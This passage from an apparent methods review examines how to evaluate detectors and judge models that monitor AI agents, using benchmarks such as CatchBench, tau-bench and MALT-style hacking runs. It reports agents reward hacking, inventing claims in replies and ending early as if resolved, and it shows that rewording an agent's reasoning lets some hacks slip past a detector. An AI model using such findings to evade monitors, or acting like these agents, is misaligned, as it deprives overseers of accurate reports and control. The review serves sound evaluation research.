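| Sanitised | The request, and explicit references to hacking in the agent's messages | 0.947 | 0.62 |
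| Stripped | The request, and all the text of the agent's messages | 0.917 | 0.44 |

These figures pool results from three judges. One table in the paper attributes them to GPT-5.4 alone, but that model's own AUCs are higher, at 0.972 on the sanitised version and 0.954 on the stripped one.

The AUC falls only modestly when the agent's messages are blanked, so the commands and their outputs seem to contain much of the evidence. But at a usable threshold, recall almost halves. This drop doesn't prove that the judges were using a shortcut, because an agent's stated plan can be legitimate evidence of what it was doing.

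The sanitised version also still contained some of the original clue. Belenky and colleagues used a list of phrases and a language model to find statements in which the agent revealed its adversarial assignment, such as calling itself an authorised red-team tester. They found such statements in 1,246 of the 3,632 sanitised runs (34.3%) and dropped those runs. The true share may be lower, because they tuned the search to miss as few statements as possible and did not check the matches by hand.

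A further problem is that the descriptions of the two edited versions mention edits only to the hacks. If the benign runs kept their original wording, a detector could identify the sanitised hacks by the style of the model that rewrote them, and the stripped hacks by their blank messages.

This possibility matters most for the detector that Belenky and colleagues trained, a small network that produces a numerical summary of each run for a simple classifier. Its AUC was 0.947 on runs with the agent's text, but 0.621 when they removed that text at test time. The second figure reflects both the lost evidence and a format the network had not seen in training. When they trained a new network on stripped runs, its AUC was 0.763, so commands and outputs help, though the text helps much more. Rewriting the benign runs with the same model, as METR did for MALT, and training again would show how much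 of the text's value comes from the rewriter's style.

They also tried two edits that should not change the verdict. Removing or shuffling the markers that distinguish commands from other text changed the AUC by at most 0.005. For the second edit, a language model took 30 correctly detected hacks and reworded their reasoning in neutral technical terms, leaving the commands unchanged. The detector still flagged 23. The count could only fall, because all 30 had been detected before the edit. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its suspicious content would show how many of the seven losses came from rewording alone.

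In these data, the runs closest to a benign trace with the mark are those in which the agent received the request but did not earn a reward by hacking. GPT-5.4's median suspicion score was 0.94 for these runs and 0.05 for ordinary benign ones. Belenky and colleagues regard the high scores as a correct response to the adversarial context and left these runs out of their comparison with the judge. The scores look more like false alarms if the detector is supposed to tell whether an agent hacked. But the group includes runs that earned no reward at all, and some of those agents may have tried to hack and failed, so someone would have to read the runs to know which scores were wrong.

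### When the trace lacks the evidence

A verdict can respond to the right evidence only if that evidence is in the trace. Adeniji and colleagues could check this in their audit because they controlled the tool. They made the calculator return a wrong value in a random 15% of calls and logged the true value beside it. For each error, they could compare the true value, the returned value, the value the agent used next, and the final answer. They ran eight models on arithmetic, with up to 1,000 traces each, and five on chemistry questions that required looking up molecular energies.

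Because the errors were random, their effect on accuracy could also be measured fairly. Runs that loop make more calls and therefore encounter more errors, so comparing runs with and without errors exaggerates the effect. For one model, that comparison gave an accuracy gap of about 26 points. The gap fell to 8.4 points when runs were compared by whether the first call returned a wrong result, which chance decides before the runs can diverge. The effect was largest for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy was 77.4% after a correct first result and 23.6% after a wrong one.

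Many planted tool errors did no harm. In one example, the calculator returns 29 when the correct value is 30, and the agent carries on with 30 without calling the tool again or mentioning the error. One automatic label correctly records that the error did not spread, and another that the agent made no visible check, but neither shows that the agent recovered. Depending on the model, such silent corrections made up between 10% and 85% of the errors whose outcome the rules could determine. A benchmark that labelled every run with a planted tool error as an agent failure would mislabel these cases.

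In other cases, neither the wrong value nor the true one seemed to reappear, so the rules could not show which one the agent had used. This happened with 12 of 17 errors for one model in the pilot and 56 of 155 for another. Adeniji and colleagues then revised the rules to recognise values inside longer expressions and values restated in the agent's text. The unresolved cases fell to 2 and 6, so most of the traces had contained the evidence. In the larger arithmetic runs, 1% to 11% of errors remained unresolved, and "undetermined" is a better label for these than either answer.

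Some questions have no clear answer even with a complete log. The audit's two blind annotators agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value the agent carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 on whether it had made a quiet correction. In the chemistry task, agents used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of the 702 cases that the rules could decide. The researchers' log contained the true energy, but a detector given only what the agent saw would have little reason to flag the wrong value.

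Another useful edit is to add missing information. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) kept the cases and labels fixed and added one field at a time to the input of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. On a test of deception, adding the deceptive goal given to the tested model raised the AUC by 0.050. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of choices from text adventures, the labels depend on annotated consequences missing from the input, so a wrong verdict there may not be due to a flaw in the detector.

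A large gain can also expose a faulty label. One test in *SycophancyEval* is meant to find models that defer to a user's mistaken suggestion, but its official label records only whether the model's answer was wrong. Giving Jev the correct answer, which is evidence about correctness rather than deference, raised its AUC on that label from 0.540 to 0.941. Guo and colleagues also scored Jev against a label for whether the answer had moved toward the user's suggestion. On that label, the same addition lowered the AUC from 0.712 to 0.288, well below chance.

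### Explanations and the choice of the faulty step

Many detectors also name the step where the run went wrong or explain their verdict. These outputs can be right even when the verdict is worthless, so they don't show that the verdict came from reasoning. One judge that Mohammadi tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 of 0.852 was about what it would have scored by flagging every run. Yet it named the exact planted step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Always naming the same step would have been right in at most 100 of the 300 faulty runs, so position does not explain this result. The judge's choice of step depended on the trace, even though it flagged nearly every run whether or not it was faulty.

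The step a detector picks as faulty is evidence that it can locate faults only if it picks more accurately than a rule based on position. For the pick to support the detector's verdict, the detector must give different verdicts on the faulty run and its clean original.

A judge's explanation can mention the decisive evidence even when its verdict doesn't reflect it. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise or claim to its reply. The 14-billion-parameter judge missed 41 of these even when it saw every step. Its explanation discussed the reply in 39 of those misses, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the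 procedure. Of the four invented sentences used, the judge caught the one about a voucher in all 8 runs that contained it, but it caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs, so its few successes may depend on wording.

A wrong explanation doesn't make a verdict baseless either. This judge flagged all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product, and none of the clean originals. In 35 of the 50, it called the fault a wrong choice of tool, which is a defensible description of a pointless call.

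Editing the evidence a judge cites is a better test of its reasoning than reading its explanation. Suppose a judge flags a refund and its explanation cites a skipped eligibility check. The tester can restore the check, replay the run and apply the judge again. If the judge still flags the refund but cites a different reason, that suggests the missing check did not produce the first verdict, unless the run contains a second fault.

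The same test applies to importance scores, which estimate how much each action contributed to a verdict. Belenky and colleagues deleted the actions with the highest scores for their own detector and reran the GPT-5.4 judge on the shortened traces. Deleting one such action lowered the judge's AUC from 0.951 to 0.939, compared with 0.943 for deleting a random action. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the two detectors use the same signal, because the AUCs for the two kinds of deletion never differed by more than 0.019 and were both 0.928 after five deletions.

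### When the edit is at fault

Deleting actions can change the true label. If the deleted action was the exploit itself, the remaining trace may no longer show a hack, and a good detector should stop flagging it. Surface edits can also change the label. Replacing an e-mail address can turn a colleague into an outsider, and if the label is deception, rewording an agent's reasoning can remove the only evidence of intent. Reviewers should label each edited trace without seeing the original or the label that the editor expects. The tester can then drop or relabel pairs in which the edit did not have its intended effect.

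An edit can also leave a record that no real run would produce. In 75 of the faulty runs from the support desk, the agent refunded the full price of an order, but its reply still stated the smaller amount it was authorised to refund. When Mohammadi had a language model do the job, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded. The mismatch gives a judge that sees the steps a second way to notice the fault. In another 25 runs, the agent skipped the eligibility check but stated the correct amount. The judge flagged all of those too, so it did not need the mismatch to catch a skipped check.

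Some verdicts change without any edit. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the models, the judge that saw only the reply gave the same decision as before on 289 of 400 runs, and the judge that saw every step did so on 392. A tester should run the detector at least twice on the unedited traces, under the same settings, to learn how often verdicts change on their own. It also helps to pass some traces through the editing program without changing their content. If verdicts change more often after this sham edit than on a plain rerun, the program itself is altering the traces in a way that affects the detector.

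Rerunning the agent adds another source of variation. Adeniji and colleagues ran one model twice on the same questions with its sampling temperature set to zero (temperature controls randomness). On 8% of the questions, its answer was right in one run and wrong in the other. A single rerun therefore cannot show that an edit caused a different outcome. Replaying a fixed list of tool calls avoids this problem.

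Success on edited traces may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk, an automatic checker flagged 13 of 60 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent gave an answer that read like a resolution, whereas the planted versions always ended with a holding message. A tester could take one of these real failures, add the missing actions, replay the run, and write a reply that fits the new outcome. The original and repaired runs would then test the judge on the kind of early stop it misses.

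## Report each source separately, with its uncertainty

These checks give a separate result for each source. The order of the tools reveals the labels in injecagent, for example, but not in n8n. If a builder publishes one score for the whole benchmark, readers cannot tell how much of the score came from sources that failed a check.

Across the six configuration sources in CatchBench combined, the Llama judge has an F1 of 0.695, the scanner that combines five rules has 0.654, and flagging everything, which serves as the floor, has 0.601. A policy could exploit only the leak in injecagent by keeping the first tool and flagging the rest there, and flagging everything in the other five sources. It would find all 2,893 excess capabilities and raise 3,501 false alarms, for an F1 of 5,786/9,287, or 0.623. That is 0.022 above the floor, about two-fifths of the combined scanner's lead, without assessing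 whether any capability is excessive. Separate scores would expose this, because the policy scores 1.000 on injecagent and exactly the floor on each of the other five sources.

Pooling can also change which method looks best. The scanner's subject rule, which compares each tool's subject with the task's, scores 0.642 on the pooled data, well behind the judge. It beats the judge on n8n, by 0.514 to 0.362, but trails it on crewai, by 0.451 to 0.518. Zhao and colleagues regard only these two sources as evidence about methods. No interval is available for either difference, so the order could be due to chance. The scoring program that Zhao and colleagues distribute prints both per-source and pooled scores.

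### Averaging over items or over cases

In this task, the items are capabilities and the cases are configurations. Zhao and colleagues add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all capabilities and calculate one F1 from the totals. This micro-averaging gives more weight to configurations with more capabilities. The median configuration declares only 3 capabilities, but one server declares 622 and has 9.2% of the weight. The mcp source has 44.6% of the weight but 12.1% of the configurations.

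Suppose nine of ten configurations have two excess capabilities each and the tenth has 300. A detector finds all 18 in the small configurations and none in the large one. Its recall over all excess capabilities is 18/318, or 6%, but its average recall per configuration is 90%. The 6% estimates the share of all excess capabilities the detector would find, and the 90% measures how well it does on a typical configuration.

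To average F1 over cases, the tester has to choose a value for 0/0, which is the F1 when a configuration has no excess capabilities and the detector flags none. In n8n, 183 of the 219 configurations have no excess capabilities, so a detector that never flags anything averages 0.84 if 0/0 counts as 1, and 0 if it counts as 0. It is better to average recall over the configurations that have excess capabilities and to report the false-alarm rate on the rest separately.

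### One server and one unread reply

On mcp, the best method beats the floor by 0.008 across all 144 servers, but by 0.104 without the server that declares 622 capabilities. The 0.008 must be the judge's margin, because none of the rules beats the floor of 0.654 on all 144 servers, and the judge scored 0.662 under the earlier version of the scoring program. That version discarded five of the judge's replies, including the one for the large server, and so counted 337 false negatives against the judge. The difference between the two margins therefore doesn't show that the large server is unusually hard.

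Stray spaces in the declared names caused three of the five mismatches. In another case the judge had corrected a spelling mistake in the source data, and in the last it had shortened a name to one that matched two capabilities. Discarding these replies cut the judge's pooled recall from 0.839 to 0.741 and its F1 from 0.695 to 0.659. Zhao and colleagues now count an unparsed reply as an abstention. They leave that configuration out of the method's score and report how many configurations each method covered.

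Recording an abstention is fairer than inventing 337 misses, but it leaves the judge's performance on that server unknown. The two published scores imply that the judge flagged about 1,600 capabilities on the other 143 servers, about 1,010 of them correctly. Depending on its answers for the large server, its F1 on all 144 could be from about 0.61 to 0.80. Matching names more tolerantly is better where it works, and would have recovered some of the five replies.

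A report should give coverage in items as well as cases. The judge's score covers 99.6% of the configurations but less than 91% of the capabilities. Comparisons should use only the cases that both methods answered, because otherwise a detector could raise its score by abstaining on hard ones. On the shared configurations, the combined scanner scores 0.648 and the judge scores 0.048 higher (95% interval 0.021 to 0.074). A buyer also needs the lower figure of 0.659, since an unreadable reply raises no alarm in live use.

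### Reading the six sources

The table gives the best method on each source, using only the configurations that the judge's score covers.

| Source | Best method | F1 | Floor | Margin (95% interval) | What decides the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Llama judge | 0.518 | 0.388 | 0.130 (0.066 to 0.194) | Margin survives the checks made |
| n8n | Subject rule | 0.528 | 0.154 | 0.374 (0.237 to 0.505) | Margin survives the checks made |
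| mcp | Llama judge | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.104 (0.058 to 0.158) | One server |
| sweagent | Subject rule | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.000 (−0.007 to 0.007) | One label rule |
| injecagent | Llama judge | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.240 (0.232 to 0.249) | Tool order reveals the labels |
| synthetic | Llama judge | 0.972 | 0.763 | 0.209 (0.163 to 0.252) | Surface features reveal the planted tools |

Choosing the best of eight methods after seeing their scores favours methods that scored well by chance. Zhao and colleagues included the effect of this choice in the uncertainty by resampling the configurations many times and picking the best method again each time.

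The intervals do not account for faults in how the cases were made. The interval for injecagent is among the narrowest in the table, although a rule that uses only position gets a perfect score on that source.

The sweagent result depends on the decision to label unused tools as excess. The subject rule's interval there is so narrow that the rule probably flags almost everything.

The margins on crewai and n8n are the most informative, but the label judges agreed least on these two sources. The intervals don't account for labelling errors, so some of each margin may be label noise.

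On both sources, a blind baseline that uses only tool position scores higher than the floor. On crewai, the rule that keeps the first tool scores 0.446. The judge leads it by 0.072, a little more than half its lead over the floor. On n8n, where the position effect is reversed, a rule that flags only the first tool catches 26 of the 46 excess capabilities with 219 flags, for an F1 of 0.196. The subject rule still leads it by 0.318 on the same configurations. Position therefore explains little of the n8n margin but may explain a good part of the crewai margin.

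Reporting results by source can show that scores differ, but not why. *DSABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that query several databases, reports results by source corpus and warns against ranking the corpora by difficulty. Its corpora also differ in how many databases a task requires and in the rules for accepting an answer.

### Resample the unit that was sampled

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Resampling the 660 tau-bench runs one by one would usually give too narrow an interval, because four models attempted each of the 165 tasks and several of them tend to fail the same hard task.

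Zhao and colleagues resample tasks instead:

1. Draw 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks with replacement, to match the original numbers.
2. Take all four attempts at every task drawn.
3. Calculate the score on these runs.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

The design effect shows roughly how much this can matter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With four attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. For a simple average, the 660 runs would then be equivalent to 264 independent runs, and the standard error would be 1.6 times as large as it would be if the runs were independent. If all four attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the 660 runs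 would be equivalent to 165 independent runs.

For an average score, a tester can also correct the standard error directly. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of results, *s̄* is their mean, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different results in the same group. When results in a group rise and fall together, these products are mostly positive and the error grows. Software such as *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups automatically, but the tester still has to supply the groups, which is another use for the identifiers in a provenance record.

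The right unit to resample may be larger than a single case. Zhao and colleagues resample configurations on crewai, but its 298 agent roles come from 105 repositories, and roles by the same developers probably resemble each other. If every repository had the average of 2.8 roles and the correlation between roles in the same repository were 0.5, the interval for the judge's margin over the floor would widen from 0.066–0.194 to about 0.04–0.22. It would still exclude zero, but the interval for the judge's smaller lead over the position rule might not.

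These methods need enough groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, below which the corrected errors tend to be too small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model of the groups for small test sets. Tau-bench has enough tasks but only four models, so its intervals are a poor guide to runs by a fifth model. The same limit applies to sources. The judge's pooled F1 has an interval of 0.633 to 0.745, but every resample contains the same six sources in the same proportions, so the interval applies only to more configurations from those sources. The result on a seventh source could fall well outside it, as the judge's scores of 0.362 on n8n and 0.990 on injecagent already do.

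### Variation between seeds and between runs

A trained detector's score can also change with the random seed that sets its starting weights. With a single seed, the graph detector GAAN scored an AUC of 0.850 on SWE-Gym, the highest of any method there, but its mean over twenty seeds was 0.774 (standard deviation 0.091). The mean for DOMINANT, another graph detector, changed by more than 0.10 when the number of seeds increased from five to twenty. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean over seeds for such detectors.

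More seeds give a better estimate of a detector's average score on the runs in the benchmark, but they add no information about other runs. One example is the set of coding runs with altered links that Zhao and colleagues use only for diagnosis. On these runs, they compared a graph detector with a rule that picks the step with the longest link, considering only steps that the editing script could have altered.

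| What varies | Graph detector's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty seeds, same 188 runs | 0.031 | 0.012 to 0.049 |
| Resampled runs, one seed | 0.011 | −0.053 to 0.074 |

The detector's average lead on these 188 runs is clearly above zero across seeds. But the uncertainty across runs is too large to tell which method would do better on new runs, partly because the two methods ranked the steps differently in only 39 of the 188. Reporting only the seed interval would make the result look more certain than it is.

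Prompted judges also vary from one pass to the next. GPT-6 Astra identified the faulty step correctly in 47.6% of the 126 failed runs on one pass and in 50.0% on another. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% both times but named a different step on the second pass in nine runs. Most of the published judge scores come from a single pass, so their intervals don't include this variation.

### When an interval contains zero

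If the interval for a difference contains zero, the data do not establish which method is better, but a narrow interval can still rule out a large difference. On sweagent, the interval of −0.007 to 0.007 rules out any gain over the floor large enough to matter. On tau-bench, the detector that combines run size with dependency features has an AUC of 0.662 on complete traces, and Zhao and colleagues require 0.70 for a useful warning. The difference is −0.038, with an interval of −0.099 to 0.020, so the detector's AUC could be far below 0.70 or slightly above it. They estimate that excluding zero would take about 434 tasks, 2.6 times the present number, if the difference stayed the same.

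Anyone claiming that two methods perform equally well should state beforehand the smallest difference that would matter. The whole uncertainty interval for the difference in performance then has to lie within that margin on either side of zero.

An interval that excludes zero can also mislead when it is one of many. On the 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 0.095, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.175. But this pair is one of 28 among eight judges, and some pairs will look different by luck. Zhao and colleagues apply Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, and keeps each corrected value at least as large as the one before it. The corrected *p*-value for this pair is 0.811, so the lead is unresolved. Of the 118 comparisons they declared before scoring, 47 remained significant after correction. They report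 the rest as unresolved, which is more useful to readers than a ranking that the next sample might reverse.

### A reporting template

Each detector needs one entry per source. The table fills in three such entries from the CatchBench results.

| Field | Llama judge on injecagent | Llama judge on crewai | Subject rule on n8n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label process | Tool's role in the original test | Two other model judges agree | Two model judges agree |
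| Coverage | 340 of 340 configurations | 298 of 298 | 219 of 219 |
| Floor | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.154 |
| Best blind baseline | 1.000 (keep the first tool) | 0.446 (keep the first tool) | 0.196 (flag the first tool) |
| Detector score (95% interval) | 0.990 (0.984 to 0.996) | 0.518 (0.442 to 0.586) | 0.514 (0.355 to 0.642) |
| Held-out score | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Verdict | Check on construction | Undetermined | Evidence about the method, on this source |

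For a fixed rule or a prompted judge, the held-out score equals the ordinary score if the developers can show they never consulted the source. If they can't, the verdict applies only to that source.

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Evidence about the method | The detector beats the best blind baseline, the interval for its lead excludes zero, no single case or abstention could reverse the result, and the detector had no part in the labels |
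| Check on construction | A blind baseline clearly beats the floor and does about as well as the detector, or the provenance record shows that the builders' procedure marks the positives |
| Undetermined | Neither set of conditions holds, for instance because nobody has shown that the blind baselines can find a planted leak |

These rules are stricter than those of Zhao and colleagues, who count crewai as evidence because the judge beats the floor. On crewai, the judge leads the position rule by only 0.072, with no published interval. Its lead on n8n is 0.318, also with no published interval, but this would remain above zero even if the interval were twice as wide as the one for the judge's margin over the floor. The n8n verdict rests on 46 excess capabilities, so it is provisional until people have checked the labels.

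A verdict also applies to only one version of the source. If the builder shuffles a list whose order leaks the answer, or corrects some labels, every detector needs a new score on the changed cases. *DSABench* has a similar policy for its tasks and warns that old scores cannot be reinterpreted as improvements after a revision.
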